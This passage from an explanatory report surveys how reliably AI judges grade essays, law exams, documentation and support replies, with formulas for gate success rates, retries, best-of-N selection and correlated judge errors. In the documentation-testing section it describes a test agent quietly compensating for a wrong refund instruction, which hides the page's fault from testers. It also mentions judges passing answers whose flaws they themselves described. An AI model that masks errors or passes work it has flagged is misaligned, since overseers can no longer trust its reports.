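Here *m* is the average score from the three best open models. All three gave one 610-word essay a 3, so its *s* is about 3.7, which the method converted to a 4. The human score was 5. The method raised QWK to 0.76, about the level of human raters, on essays it had not used for the conversion.

The same conversion using length alone reached 0.69, higher than any of the open models. A program that counts words can therefore match human ratings more closely than an AI model that reads the essays. Length predicts ratings because students who write more also tend to write better, but writers could raise their scores by padding. In the formula above, doubling an essay's length adds 0.96 to *s*, enough to gain a full point on the six-point scale if the models' scores stay the same. A publisher could use such a formula to estimate the quality of a batch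 of essays, but should not use it to decide whether to release individual ones.

Results from one institution may not hold at another. In *Machine–human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments* (Corsi, Abo-Tabik and colleagues, 2026), three models marked 761 psychology assignments from three British universities. The highest QWK was 0.62 at Cambridge, 0.42 at Nottingham and 0.35 at Manchester Metropolitan. GPT-5.4 had the highest QWK at Cambridge but the lowest at Manchester Metropolitan. Only one official mark was available for each assignment, so the study could not measure how well human markers agreed with each other. Earlier studies of British university marking found correlations between markers of 0.47 to 0.93, a range that includes the best model's rank correlation at Cambridge, 0.67.

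Corsi and colleagues also compared 27 versions of the instructions on a fifth of the assignments. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash had the smallest errors with no rubric, as long as the prompt stated how often the university awarded each grade. GPT-5.4 did best with a short description of the grades and a warning not to bunch marks in the middle. All three models still gave weak work too much credit and strong work too little, so averaging their marks did not remove this error.

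Exam regulators have so far been cautious about AI marking. England's regulator, Ofqual, told exam boards in September 2023 that using AI as the sole marker breaks its rules, according to Tes' *Exams*. Ofqual's concerns include bias, inaccuracy and a lack of transparency. The rules also define an assessor as a person, according to Gateway Qualifications' *AI not permitted as the sole marker of learners’ work*. Ofqual wrote in Tes that it sees potential for AI in training markers and in quality assurance. The eAA, an industry body for electronic assessment, responds that human markers get tired and become inconsistent, so AI should be judged on whether it makes marking more accurate and fair within an established process. Using AI to flag marks for a second person to review would meet both Ofqual's and the eAA's concerns.

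### Law exams

Law exams show how much the marking scheme matters. In *GradeLegal*, Al Zubaer, Wendlinger and colleagues (2026) had 27 models mark German exam answers on a scale from 0 to 18. With a sample solution and a rubric, GPT-5 reached a quadratic weighted kappa (QWK) of 0.91 in public law, which matched the agreement between human markers. The highest QWK in criminal law was 0.60.

The subject may not be the only reason for this difference. There were just 16 public-law answers, which students wrote in five hours with only law books to help them. The 71 criminal-law answers were about four times as long, and students spent several months on them. The instructor wrote the public-law rubric, while another legal expert reconstructed the criminal-law one from the instructor's guidance.

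In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners*, Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues (2026) traced a large disagreement to a gap in the marking rules. Three Thai bar examiners and 26 AI judges marked the same 15 answers. All had the question, the official marking rules and the model answer.

One candidate correctly concluded that a supplier could demand payment from a company, but cited only a general rule about changes of directors. The candidate left out the exception for people who act in good faith, which was decisive in the reference answer. The three examiners gave the answer 1, 7 and 8 out of 10. Among three leading AI judges, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 Pro gave it 5.5, and Gemini 3.1 Pro gave it 6.

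All three AI judges noticed the missing provision and named it in their explanations. The marking rules allow 0 to 1 point for a correct conclusion with unusable reasoning, 5 to 6 for acceptable reasoning and 7 to 8 for good reasoning, but they do not specify how to score an answer that omits the decisive provision. The same problem affected two other answers. On the remaining 12, agreement was similar, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.73 among the examiners and 0.79 among the three AI judges.

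Akarajaradwong and colleagues conclude that AI judges adopt the majority view among the examiners and miss the minority view. On average, 22 of the 26 judges gave the three disputed answers at least 5 points. But three answers and one strict examiner are little evidence about minority views in general, and a score of 5.5 falls between the lenient and strict examiners' scores. The leading AI judges would agree with the two lenient examiners in passing the candidate's answer if the pass mark were 5, but with the strict examiner in failing it if the pass mark were 7. The examiners could settle this by adding a rule on how many points to deduct when an answer omits a decisive provision.

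The smaller judges had problems that an average score would not show. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave each of the 15 answers either 3.5 or 7.5. GPT-5.4 Mini repeatedly described the reasoning as wrong or incomplete but gave high marks because the conclusion was correct. If such a judge's scores decided which answers were released, an answer could go out with a fault that the judge had described in its explanation.

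Tests with obvious verdicts would not expose most of these problems. The panel of three judges in *GPBam* passed such a test, with median scores of 100 for the reference solutions and 0 for deliberately unsuitable answers. *GPBam* calls this the easy case because the judges could see the reference solution. When Claude Opus 5 marked 21 of the essays, it agreed with the panel on the worst ones but was much stricter with the better ones. It marked these down mainly for invented legal provisions and reversed conclusions, which the panel appeared to penalise less.

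*GPBam* has no human marks to show which judge was right, and human marks would not settle every case because markers disagree. It cites an earlier study in which many markers graded the same law exams, and the highest and lowest marks for an answer differed by an average of 6.47 points out of 18.

### Technical documentation

Many statements in software documentation are either true or false, and a checker with access to the code can compare them with what each function does. The benchmarks above contain no documentation, but related results suggest that this comparison is unreliable. In Jain and colleagues' study, most models usually accepted invalid feedback on students' programs, even though the programs were short.

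A checker may also confuse two features with similar names. In one LongJudgeBench item, a user asked how to implement Streamable HTTP, Anthropic's recently released method for sending data. The answer, about 14,000 tokens long, mostly described an older Anthropic streaming feature. Qwen3-Max treated the two as the same and gave the answer 8.85 out of 10, while the human score was 5.37. A model is particularly likely to make this mistake with new software, which may not have existed when the model's training data was collected. The checker therefore needs the code or specification for the version the page describes.

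A team can also test a page by having a second AI agent follow its instructions. For example, the headphone shop's instructions for issuing refunds through its payment software might look correct but tell developers to enter the amount in dollars when the software expects cents.

To test the page, the team sets up a copy of the software with an invented order and asks an agent to refund $20. The agent gets the page but not the code, other documentation or internet access. It enters 20, as the page instructs, and the software refunds 20 cents. A program then compares the refund with the expected $20 and reports a failure. The final check is on the refund, which a program can measure exactly, rather than on the prose.

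The test can still miss the error if the agent works around it. For example, the agent may see a message confirming a refund of $0.20, guess the cause and send the remaining $19.80, which makes the total correct but leaves the page wrong. The team should look at every action the agent took and count a correction or a guess as a possible fault in the page. If the agent's training lets it fill in a missing step, it will do so each time, so repeating the test with the same model will not reveal the problem.

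An agent's success on one task also does not show that the rest of the page is right. The agent can complete its task even if the instructions for partial refunds are wrong or the page fails to warn that a refund cannot be reversed. It can also follow a badly organised page that would confuse a person, and it will not notice a false explanation of why a step is necessary unless the explanation affects what it does.

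The agent can also fail for reasons unrelated to the page, so the team may reject a good page. The team can estimate both kinds of error by planting faults, as Wang and colleagues did. It could take 20 pages known to be correct and make a damaged copy of each by deleting a step or changing a unit. If the agent completed its task with 6 of the damaged copies and 18 of the originals, α would be 0.30 and β would be 0.90. These rates would apply only to faults like the planted ones, and the team would need to check separately for missing warnings.

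### Support replies

Support replies have to follow rules, and *The Stability Trap* (Shergadwala, 2026) tested how consistently AI judges check whether a text has followed its instructions. The study comes from Workday, which makes human resources software. Four models wrote 320 performance reviews and statements of career goals about invented employees. The same four models then judged each text 90 times, answering yes or no to questions about individual instructions.

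The judges' verdicts had over 99% agreement between runs, but their reasons varied much more. Shergadwala grouped equivalent reasons and calculated how often a judge gave its most common one.

| Instruction | Runs with the most common reason |
|---|---|
| Use a required phrase about an area for growth | 99% |
| Include at least two project examples | 96% |
| Include at least two of the listed skills | 92% |
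| Open with a punchy slogan | 83% |
| Avoid absolute terms such as "always" | 47% |
| Sound action-oriented | 35% |
| Keep the career statement within its word limit | 30% |
| Use no more than 200 words in the review | 19% |

The judges gave consistent reasons when they could point to a particular item in the text. They could not count words reliably, so an ordinary program should do that. A judge might report 185 words in one run and 192 in another, and pass the text both times.

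A judge that gives different reasons in different runs has not necessarily made a mistake. To show that a text sounds action-oriented, it can quote "lead" in one run and "transform" in another, and both may be good evidence. Reasons that stay the same can also be wrong. The study did not compare the verdicts with correct answers, so it provides no values for α or β. The judges are also old models, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

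These results support the refund rubric's requirement that the checker quote a policy sentence, because this gives the checker something specific to find. Each question should also cover only one requirement. On a question that combined several conditions, the smallest judge was consistent with its own answers only 88.6% of the time.

The study left out conditional instructions, such as "if X, do Y". If Y is missing, a judge that sees only the text cannot tell whether the writer ignored the rule or the rule did not apply. Most of a shop's policy takes this form. For example, a customer can get a refund on headphones if she bought them within the last 30 days, and perhaps only if she has not opened the box. Whether a reply is right to refuse a refund therefore depends on the details of the order.

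The shop can reduce this difficulty by having a program check the conditions first and give the checker a plain instruction, such as "This order does not qualify, so the reply must not promise a refund." This works for conditions in the order record. If the rule depends on whether the headphones are faulty, someone still has to interpret the customer's description.

Even with an unconditional rule and the right policy, a checker will probably miss some false promises. In Kumar and colleagues' test, Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted about a quarter of the unsupported claims when it had the relevant document. Support replies may be easier to check, because the policy is short and each reply makes few claims, or harder, because customers describe their problems vaguely. A shop can find out only by testing its checker on its own replies.

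### What checkers catch and miss

The entries for documentation and support replies in this table rest partly on results from other kinds of text.

| Text | More likely to be caught | Often missed |
|---|---|---|
| Long reports | A wrong final answer, when the checker has the right one | A central question that gets little attention among broad coverage; one error in a report scored as a whole |
| Essays | An answer to the wrong question, when the checker has a reference solution | The difference between good and excellent work; invented legal provisions; faults that the marking rules do not cover |
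| Technical documentation | A step that fails when an agent follows it | Missing warnings; tasks nobody tested; gaps that the agent fills from its own knowledge; confusion between similar features |
| Support replies | A missing phrase or item that the instructions name; a promise that contradicts a policy sentence the checker has | A rule applied to the wrong customer, when the checker lacks the order record; breaches of a word limit |

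## What success rate can one check deliver?

The number of errors that reach customers depends on how often the writer is right, as well as on the checker. In the shop's batch of 1,000 replies, a gate raised the success rate from 80% to 92.3%. A shop that wants 99% can work backwards with the same arithmetic to calculate how good its checker has to be.

### The formula for one gate

Let *p* be the share of the writer's outputs that are acceptable before any check. The checker accepts a share β of those and a share α of the rest. Of all outputs, *p*β are therefore acceptable and accepted, and (1 − *p*)α are unacceptable but accepted anyway. The success rate *r* is the acceptable share of everything accepted:

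*r* = *p*β / (*p*β + (1 − *p*)α)

This is Bayes' rule, and the denominator is the coverage. If the writer is right 90% of the time, β is 0.95 and α is 0.30, then *r* = 0.855 / (0.855 + 0.030), or 96.6%, and the coverage is 88.5%.

The formula is simpler in terms of odds, the number of acceptable outputs for each unacceptable one. Aksu (2026), in *Odds Law*, a theory of how to build reliable systems from unreliable parts, writes it this way:

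*r* / (1 − *r*) = *p* / (1 − *p*) × β / α

The check multiplies the odds of success by β/α. Here the writer's odds are 9 to 1 and β/α is 3.17, which gives 28.5 to 1, or 96.6% again. If α equals β, the check doesn't change the success rate, however many outputs it blocks.

A target of 99% means odds of 99 to 1. The shop starts at 9 to 1, so it needs a β/α of at least 11. With β at 0.95, α can be at most about 0.086. A target of 99.9% means odds of 999 to 1, which requires a β/α of at least 111 and an α of at most about 0.0086. The checker in this example passes 30 of every 100 bad replies and would have to pass fewer than one to meet the 99.9% target.

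The table gives the highest α that meets each target when β is 0.95.

| Writer's own success rate | Target 95% | Target 99% | Target 99.9% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.20 | 0.038 | 0.0038 |
| 90% | 0.45 | 0.086 | 0.0086 |
| 95% | no gate needed | 0.18 | 0.018 |
| 99% | no gate needed | no gate needed | 0.094 |

Lowering β hardly helps with these targets. A checker that never blocked a good reply would raise the success rate in the example only from 96.6% to 96.8%, while halving α would raise it to 98.3%. β mainly affects coverage.

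A better writer can help as much as a better checker. With α at 0.30, a writer that is right 97% of the time would reach a 99% success rate. But α may rise, because a stronger writer's mistakes can be harder to spot. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) measured this on HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks whose standard tests act as the checker. The tests passed 1.5% of the wrong programs by Vicuna-7B, an early open model, and 31% of those by GPT-4o. The shop should therefore measure α again whenever it changes the writer.

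Aksu assumes that the checker's errors do not depend on the writer's, both among correct outputs and among wrong ones. A shop that measures α and β on its own writer's replies to its own customers can use the formula for a single gate without this assumption, because the formula is then just arithmetic on counts. The shop needs the assumption to borrow rates from a benchmark or another writer, or to multiply the ratios of several gates in a row.

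### A judge of fire-safety answers

*Beyond Case Law* (Chae, Yeom and colleagues, 2026) used questions that people had sent to South Korea's National Fire Agency, such as how to calculate a building's floor area under the fire-safety rules, along with the agency's official replies. GPT-4o answered the questions, then marked each answer right or wrong by comparing it with the official reply. Two of the researchers then rated answers themselves, and agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.88.

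| Share of all answers | Researchers: correct | Researchers: incorrect |
|---|---|---|
| Judge accepts | 61.2% | 0.9% |
| Judge rejects | 10.8% | 27.1% |

Before the check, 72% of the answers were correct. The judge accepted 85% of the correct answers (β = 0.85) and about 3.2% of the incorrect ones (α ≈ 0.032). The ratio of these rates is 26, which raised the odds that an answer was correct from 2.6 to 1 to 68 to 1. Out of every 100 answers, the judge accepted 62.1, of which 61.2 were correct, or about 98.6%. It rejected the other 15% of the correct answers. Some of those were consistent with the official reply but less specific, and others gave more detail than a short official reply contained.

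A live gate would be unlikely to do this well, because the judge was given the official answer. An agency that already had that answer could simply send it. The α is also estimated from the 0.9% of answers that the judge wrongly accepted, which may be only a few. If the true share were twice as large, the success rate would be 97.1%.

The next table lists this judge with checkers from earlier sections and one more from Iyengar, who used eight AI judges' verdicts on answers to competition mathematics problems. It shows the success rate each would deliver for a writer that is right 90% of the time. The checkers' rates come from very different tasks, so the table is a rough guide to scale, not a ranking.

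| Checker | β | α | β/α | Success rate | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback on code, at the limits Jain and colleagues report | 0.96 | 0.75 | 1.3 | 92.0% | 93.9% |
| Mathematics answers, one of eight judges at random (Iyengar) | 0.93 | 0.51 | 1.8 | 94.3% | 88.9% |
| Claims, with the document (Kumar and colleagues) | 0.85 | 0.26 | 3.3 | 96.7% | 79.1% |
| Tool and coding tasks, GPT-6 Astra's programs (Yin and colleagues) | 0.67 | 0.05 | 13 | 99.2% | 60.8% |
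| Fire-safety answers, with the official answer (Chae and colleagues) | 0.85 | 0.032 | 26 | 99.6% | 76.8% |

Only the last two rows would reach 99%. One had an answer key, and the other consists of programs that inspect recorded actions or run code. The third row, where Gemini 2.5 Flash checked claims against a document, is the closest match to a support reply, and it falls well short of that rate.

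### Why retrying can lower the success rate

A gate leaves some customers without a reply. The system can then write another and check that too. If every request were equally hard, each accepted reply would still have the same chance of being right, so retries would raise coverage without changing the success rate.

Real requests differ in difficulty. Suppose the shop's system gets 98% of its replies right on four out of five requests but only 20% right on the rest, perhaps because those customers describe unusual cases. The checker is the same as before (β = 0.95, α = 0.30). The table shows the results for 1,000 requests, with counts rounded, when the system keeps trying until a reply passes or it runs out of attempts.

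| Attempts allowed | Right replies sent | Wrong replies sent | No reply | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 783 | 53 | 164 | 93.7% |
| 2 | 851 | 80 | 68 | 91.4% |
| 3 | 867 | 96 | 37 | 90.0% |
| 5 | 878 | 110 | 12 | 88.9% |
| Unlimited | 883 | 117 | 0 | 88.3% |

With one attempt, 83.6% of customers get a reply, and 93.7% of those replies are right. With unlimited attempts, every customer gets a reply, but only 88.3% of the replies are right, and the number of wrong replies more than doubles.

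Hard requests make up 20% of the original batch but 69% of those still waiting after the first attempt and check. Each attempt at a hard request has a 19% chance of a right reply that passes (0.20 × 0.95) and a 24% chance of a wrong reply that passes (0.80 × 0.30). The customer gets the first reply that passes, so in the long run 56% of the replies to hard requests are wrong.

Whether to retry depends on how much harm a wrong reply does. The second attempt adds 69 right replies and 28 wrong ones, while the third adds 15 right and 16 wrong. Suppose that sending no reply does neither good nor harm. If a wrong reply does twice as much harm as a right one does good, the shop should stop after two attempts. If the ratio is four to one, the shop should not retry at all.

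The example is invented, but the mixture of easy and nearly hopeless requests is common. In Iyengar's mathematics data, Llama 3 8B solves an average of 27% of the problems on a single attempt. Ten attempts produce at least one right answer to 61% of them. That figure would be 96% if all the problems were equally hard, but the model almost never solves 44 of the 128.

### The limit on resampling

*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) gave the first full account of this limit. It tested whether a weak, cheap model could match a strong one by retrying until its answer passed a check, as many researchers had hoped. The models wrote programs for two sets of short programming tasks, HumanEval and MBPP. Each task's original tests served as the check, and a much larger set of tests determined whether a program was correct.

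Incorrect programs could easily pass the original tests. One task asks for a program that returns only the positive numbers in a list. A model wrote one that also turned decimals into whole numbers, and it passed because the tests contained only whole numbers.

More attempts cannot remove the errors that a check misses, because on each task the share of wrong programs among those that pass stays the same. If a weak model's passing programs are correct less often than a strong model's first attempts, no number of retries will make the weak model as accurate. Stroebl and colleagues found several models that could never have matched a single attempt by GPT-4o.

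The researchers also calculated the best number of attempts for four models from the Llama 3.1 and Code Llama families. A correct program earned one point, a wrong program that passed lost a set number of points, and a task with no passing program scored zero. Even though the calculation treated computing as free, the best number was often below 10. With a penalty of four points, it was five or fewer for all four models. For some combinations of model and penalty it was zero, meaning it was better not to use the model at all. When the penalty was low, the best number varied a lot between models, and the researchers could not explain why.

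Their result about weak models is compatible with Iyengar's finding that tests pass a larger share of a strong model's wrong programs, because the two measure different things. Stroebl and colleagues measured the share of passing programs that are wrong, and Iyengar measured the share of wrong programs that pass, which is α. Suppose a weak model is right 10% of the time with an α of 0.015, and a strong one is right 90% of the time with an α of 0.31, and the tests pass every correct program. About 12% of the weak model's passing programs are then wrong, compared with 3% of the strong model's, because the weak model writes many more wrong programs. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) makes the same point about weak models with Bayes' rule.

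These experiments used code with weak tests, not prose, and the tests never rejected a correct program. But the ceiling follows from the arithmetic and applies to any checker with an α above zero.

Iyengar has since turned the ceiling into an exact formula. For a request on which the writer is right with probability *p*, each attempt passes with probability *s* = *p*β + (1 − *p*)α. The chance that the customer gets a right reply within *N* attempts is

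*S* = (*p*β / *s*) × (1 − (1 − *s*)ᴺ)

The first factor is the success rate of a single gate, and the second is the chance that anything passes. More attempts raise only the second factor, which approaches 1, so *S* never falls as *N* grows. This is consistent with the table of retries. *S* counts a customer with no reply as a failure, so it matches the column of right replies sent, which also keeps rising. A developer who reports only that column will conclude that retries are harmless.

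### Which checker suits retries

When rejected replies are retried, wrongly rejecting a good reply does little harm because the model can try again, but a single wrong acceptance ends the process. *Give Up to Get More* (Bae, 2026) tested a method for directing attempts to the problems most likely to be solved. It simulated both kinds of checker error on sets of hard mathematics and programming problems, where fewer than one attempt in ten succeeded, with an average budget of 16 attempts per problem. The method kept its advantage when the checker wrongly rejected 20% of correct answers, but lost nearly all of it when the checker wrongly accepted 5% of incorrect ones, because most of the hopeless problems had left the queue with an accepted wrong answer. A model that cannot solve a problem at all has a 56% chance of getting a wrong answer past such a checker in 16 attempts (1 − 0.95¹⁶).

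*More Bang for the Buck* (2026) reports that, in some tests, accepting some wrong answers early could raise the number of problems solved on a medium budget, because the system stopped wasting attempts on the hard ones. Those wrong answers still count as finished work, so a shop would be sending them to customers.

This asymmetry favours a strict pass mark. Suppose the shop raises it until β is only 0.50 but α is 0.02. With one attempt, coverage drops to 42%, which few shops would tolerate. With unlimited retries, every customer gets a reply and 97.2% of the replies are right, compared with 88.3% for the original checker. The system now needs an average of 3.4 attempts per request instead of 1.3. (The calculation assumes that a fresh attempt gives a good reply a fresh chance. If the checker has misread a clause in the policy, it may block every correct reply to that customer.)

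Iyengar found the same pattern in records of an AI agent repairing real software, where an AI checker estimated the probability that each repair was correct. With one attempt per issue, a pass mark of 0.5 cut the share of issues solved from 32.5% to 25.1%, because the checker rejected some good repairs and nothing replaced them. Issues left without a repair counted as failures, so the repairs that passed may still have been better on average. A planning method, fitted to some of the issues and tested on others, used no check for one attempt, a lenient pass mark for two, and a stricter one for four or more.

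A stricter pass mark raises *r* only if it makes α fall faster than β, and *r* stops rising if the checker gives some wrong replies its highest score. *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* (2025) describes related theoretical work on how this trade-off between the two error rates links accuracy to the amount of computation used.

### Choosing the best of several drafts

A system can also write several drafts at once and have a judge pick the best, a method known as best-of-*N*. This removes the need for a pass mark, but the judge must be able to tell which of several answers to the same request is best.

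Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, tested this on 5,000 requests from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare AI answers. Each request had four answers from Llama models, and each answer had a reference score for quality. GPT-5 scored every answer from 0 to 100, and the highest score won, with ties broken at random. The main measure was recovery:

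recovery = (quality of the judge's picks − quality of random picks) / (quality of the best answers − quality of random picks)

GPT-5's scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference scores, which many teams would consider usable, but its recovery was only 21.0%. It picked the best of four answers 31.6% of the time, compared with about 25% for random choice.

Most of the correlation came from differences between requests. Some requests get good answers from every model and others get poor ones, and this accounted for 81% of the variation in the reference scores. A judge can get a high correlation by giving high scores to all the answers to easy requests, but that doesn't help it choose among those answers. Among answers to the same request, the correlation was 0.27.

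In an idealised case, recovery equals that second correlation. Suppose quality and scores both follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and their correlation within a request is ρ. An answer that scores *s* then has an expected quality of ρ*s*. If the highest of the four scores averages *m*, the judge's pick has an average quality of ρ*m*, while a perfect judge's pick would average *m*. Recovery is therefore ρ, or 27% here. Actual recovery was 21%, and Landesberg attributes the shortfall partly to ties. GPT-5 used only about 20 different scores, and two answers to the same request got the same score 67% of the time.

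Asking the judge to compare two answers directly removed most of the ties. On 7,000 pairs, the share of ties fell from 59.8% to 3.9%, and recovery rose from 21.1% to 61.2%. The set included 500 pairs in which one answer was deliberately bad, which inflates the overall figures, but results improved on the other pairs too. Where the separate scores had tied and the reference scores had not, the direct comparison nearly always chose a winner, and it was right 78.5% of the time.

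Comparing answers lost its advantage when there were four of them. When the judge compared all six possible pairs, recovery was lower than with separate scores, at 12.3% against 26.2% for GPT-4.1 mini and 68.6% against 79.8% for GPT-5. The comparisons also used at least twice as many tokens. These tests covered only 100 and 40 requests, and GPT-5's 79.8% is so far from the 21.0% in the main test that neither figure can be relied on for another set of requests.

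The case closest to the shop's is a single model writing several drafts. Landesberg tested this on 24 requests, using GPT-4.1 mini as the judge and GPT-5.2's scores as the reference. The overall correlation was 0.70, but recovery was 2.2%. The sample is tiny, but drafts from one model tend to be alike, which makes it harder to choose between them. A shop should therefore test its judge on sets of drafts from its own system and compare the judge's picks with random ones.

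Recovery can be turned into a rough success rate. On the shop's mixture of easy and hard requests, a random draft is right 82.4% of the time. At least one of four drafts is right for 91.8% of requests, so that is the most any judge could achieve. A judge with a recovery of 21% would reach about 84.4%, less than the 88.3% from retrying until a reply passes. (Landesberg measured degrees of quality and not right or wrong, so the true figure could differ.)

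More drafts may not make up for a weak judge. As the number of drafts grows, the winner comes from the very top of the judge's scores, and Iyengar proves that its chance of being right approaches the share of right answers among those top-scored drafts. If the judge overrates many wrong answers enough to put them there, a larger pool will turn up more of them. In Iyengar's data, picking the answer with the highest combined score from several AI checkers was right 86–93% of the time on mathematics problems, against about 81% for picking an answer that a judge had accepted. On difficult science questions, picking the highest score did worse, at about 43% against 46–49% for a single accept-or-reject verdict.

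A judge may do better when it has less freedom to overrule the most common answer. In *When the Judge Should Not Decide*, Zhang, Goel and Ahmad (2026) had a small DeepSeek model choose among answers to 500 school mathematics problems. It was right 56.8% of the time, only one point better than taking the most common answer. On 30 questions about facts in documents, it did 10 points worse than the most common answer, a difference of three questions. They then let the judge overrule the most common answer on document questions only if its own choice appeared word for word in the documents and the common answer did not. For mathematics, a separate calculation with a consistency check could replace the common answer. Accuracy on the mathematics problems rose to 58.2%, but the gain over the unrestricted judge could be chance.

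Support replies have no "most common answer", since no two are worded alike, but the shop can restrict its judge in a similar way. It can run the policy check on every draft and let the judge choose only among those that pass, so the judge can't pick a reply that promises 60 days just because its tone is friendly. This alone doesn't solve the problem with retries, because picking any passing draft out of four gives the same success rate as allowing four attempts, 89.3% in the example.

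The number of drafts that pass is more useful, because it shows which requests are hard. Suppose the shop sends one of the passing drafts only if at least three of the four pass. On the same 1,000 requests, it would send 797 right replies and 29 wrong ones, a success rate of 96.5% at a coverage of 82.6%. With a single attempt, the same checker let through 53 wrong replies and slightly fewer right ones. The improvement depends on the checker's mistakes varying from draft to draft. If the writer promises 60 days in every draft and the checker always accepts it, all four drafts pass and the customer gets the wrong answer.

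## Do additional checkers help?

Instead of writing more drafts, the shop could have more checkers review each reply. If three checkers each accept 30% of bad replies and their mistakes are independent, only 2.7% of bad replies will get past all three (0.30³).

The idea that more checkers help goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet, who argued in 1785 that a majority vote becomes almost certain to be right as the number of voters grows, provided each voter is right more often than not and votes independently. For checkers, independence means that among bad replies, one checker's verdict doesn't help predict the others'. This fails if some bad replies are hard for every checker to spot, or if the checkers learned the same misconceptions in training.

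### Nine judges, about two votes

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) measured how far nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, meet this condition. In the main task, each model read two sentences and decided whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it, or did neither. A hundred people had labelled each of the 1,000 pairs, and Kohli counted the most common label as correct.

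To express the overlap in their mistakes as a number of votes, score each judge 1 on an item it gets wrong and 0 on an item it gets right. If every judge's scores have variance σ² and the scores of any two judges have correlation φ, the average over *k* judges has this variance:

σ²(1 + (*k* − 1)φ) / *k*

The average over *n* independent judges would have variance σ²/*n*. Setting the two equal gives the Kish formula, named after the survey statistician Leslie Kish:

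*n* = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)φ)

The nine judges had a mean correlation (φ) of 0.391, so the equivalent number of independent judges is *n* = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 9 / 4.128, or 2.18. As the number of judges grows, *n* approaches 1/φ, which is about 2.6 here, so even a hundred judges with this correlation would be equivalent to fewer than three independent ones.

| Task | Panel of nine | Best single judge |
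|---|---|---|
| Sentence pairs, first collection | 72.0% | 71.8% |
| Sentence pairs, second collection | 77.7% | 84.2% |
| Choosing the likelier explanation of events | 88.7% | 91.2% |
| Choosing the better of two AI answers | 92.7% | 95.5% |

The comparison is a little unfair to the panel, because Kohli needed the correct labels to know which judge was best. A team choosing a judge in advance might pick a worse one. On the first task, the average member was right 67.5% of the time, so the panel beat a randomly picked judge by an average of 4.5 percentage points.

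All nine judges gave the same label to 319 items in the first task, but 29 of those labels (9.1%) were wrong. Kohli estimates that the error rate would be about 0.02% if the judges were independent. Rewording the prompt barely changed the correlation, and asking the judges to reason step by step raised it to 0.456. More sophisticated ways of combining the votes, such as giving accurate judges more weight, closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and nine independent judges.

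These were short classification tasks, and Kohli warns that the correlation may differ for open-ended text. Kohli also drew a third of the items from those on which people disagreed most, where an "error" may only mean siding with a large minority. Ambiguity doesn't fully explain the correlation, though, because the nine judges were still worth only 2.67 votes on items where at least 80% of people agreed. Checkers' errors could overlap less on an essay or a long reply, which has more faults to notice, because different checkers may notice different ones. They could also overlap more if every checker skims the same paragraph or lacks the same source.

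### Different makers, same mistakes

Models from rival companies may share more weaknesses than a shop might expect. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on 14,042 four-option multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% for random choices among the wrong options. Models from the same company made more similar errors, but so did more accurate models from different companies. Upgrading every checker therefore reduces mistakes but makes the remaining ones more likely to coincide.

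Kim and colleagues then used one model as a judge, marking other models' answers against its own. The judge gave credit for wrong answers that it shared, so it overrated models weaker than itself, especially those from its own company. This can raise α a lot. If the judge is wrong on half of the questions that the writer gets wrong, and their wrong answers match 60% of the time, the judge accepts 30% of the writer's errors. If their wrong answers matched only by chance, it would accept 17%.

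Newer models have not solved the problem. In *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, Li, Yu and Li (2026) tested 32 models from ten companies, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5, on three of Kohli's four tasks. By the Kish formula, the 32 judges were equivalent to between 1.97 and 2.23 independent votes. They also measured how far the judges' verdicts departed from the spread of human labels. Averaging the 32 judges left 34% to 44% of a single judge's variation in these departures, compared with the roughly 3% that would have remained if the departures had been uncorrelated, because averaging cancels only what the judges do not share.

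The number of votes depends on the measure used. With a second measure, Li and colleagues found that it would take the labels of 2.3 to 3.8 people to match the spread of human labels as closely as the panel did. By either measure, doubling the panel would add almost nothing.

Choosing the members carefully helped slightly more. Li and colleagues examined every possible panel of five and seven judges and found that the best panel never consisted of the most accurate individual judges. Replacing one or two of those with judges ranked 15th or lower raised accuracy by 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points, because the top judges had been duplicating one another's verdicts. The researchers chose and scored the panels on the same items, so the gains on new items could be smaller.

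*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared checkers of a different design, two decision models that write no reasoning, with three cheap language models: GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. One of its nine sets of texts was longer text, essays by learners of English, which people had rated on several criteria. The table shows how often each judge's rating exactly matched the human rating.

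| Judge | Exact matches on essays |
|---|---|
| One human rater, against the others | 51% |
| Decider (decision model) | 47–51% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 30% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 15% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 14% |
| Jev (decision model) | 13–15% |

Four of the five AI judges were too strict. People gave one of the top two levels in 36% of cases, while none of these four did so in more than about 4%. In a vote, the four would usually overrule the Decider, the only judge close to the human ratings. The Decider's exact score depends partly on rounding, because nearly half of the human averages fell midway between two levels. A gate that relied on the strict judges would block good essays, and adding more judges that are strict in the same way would not correct this. Setting a lower pass mark, using a few human-rated essays, might correct it.

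Across the seven sets with graded scales, Rao and Callison-Burch examined the 84 errors Jev was most confident about. The three language models repeated Jev's wrong answer in 242 of 252 verdicts, or 96%. The expected rate, based on their general tendency to give those answers, was 50%. For the Decider, the figures were 86.5% and 48%. Some of these errors may be disputed labels, since most of Jev's came from items the human raters had disagreed on. The median verdict of several judges never reliably beat the best single judge.

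This limits a common way to save money, in which a cheap checker decides the cases it is confident about and passes the rest to an expensive one. The combination can beat the expensive checker only on cases that the cheap one gets right and the expensive one would get wrong. In replays of the recorded verdicts with the three language models as the second stage, the best combination gained 2.7 percentage points over the best single judge, though many combinations cost less than half as much as the best language model.

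### Several gates in a row

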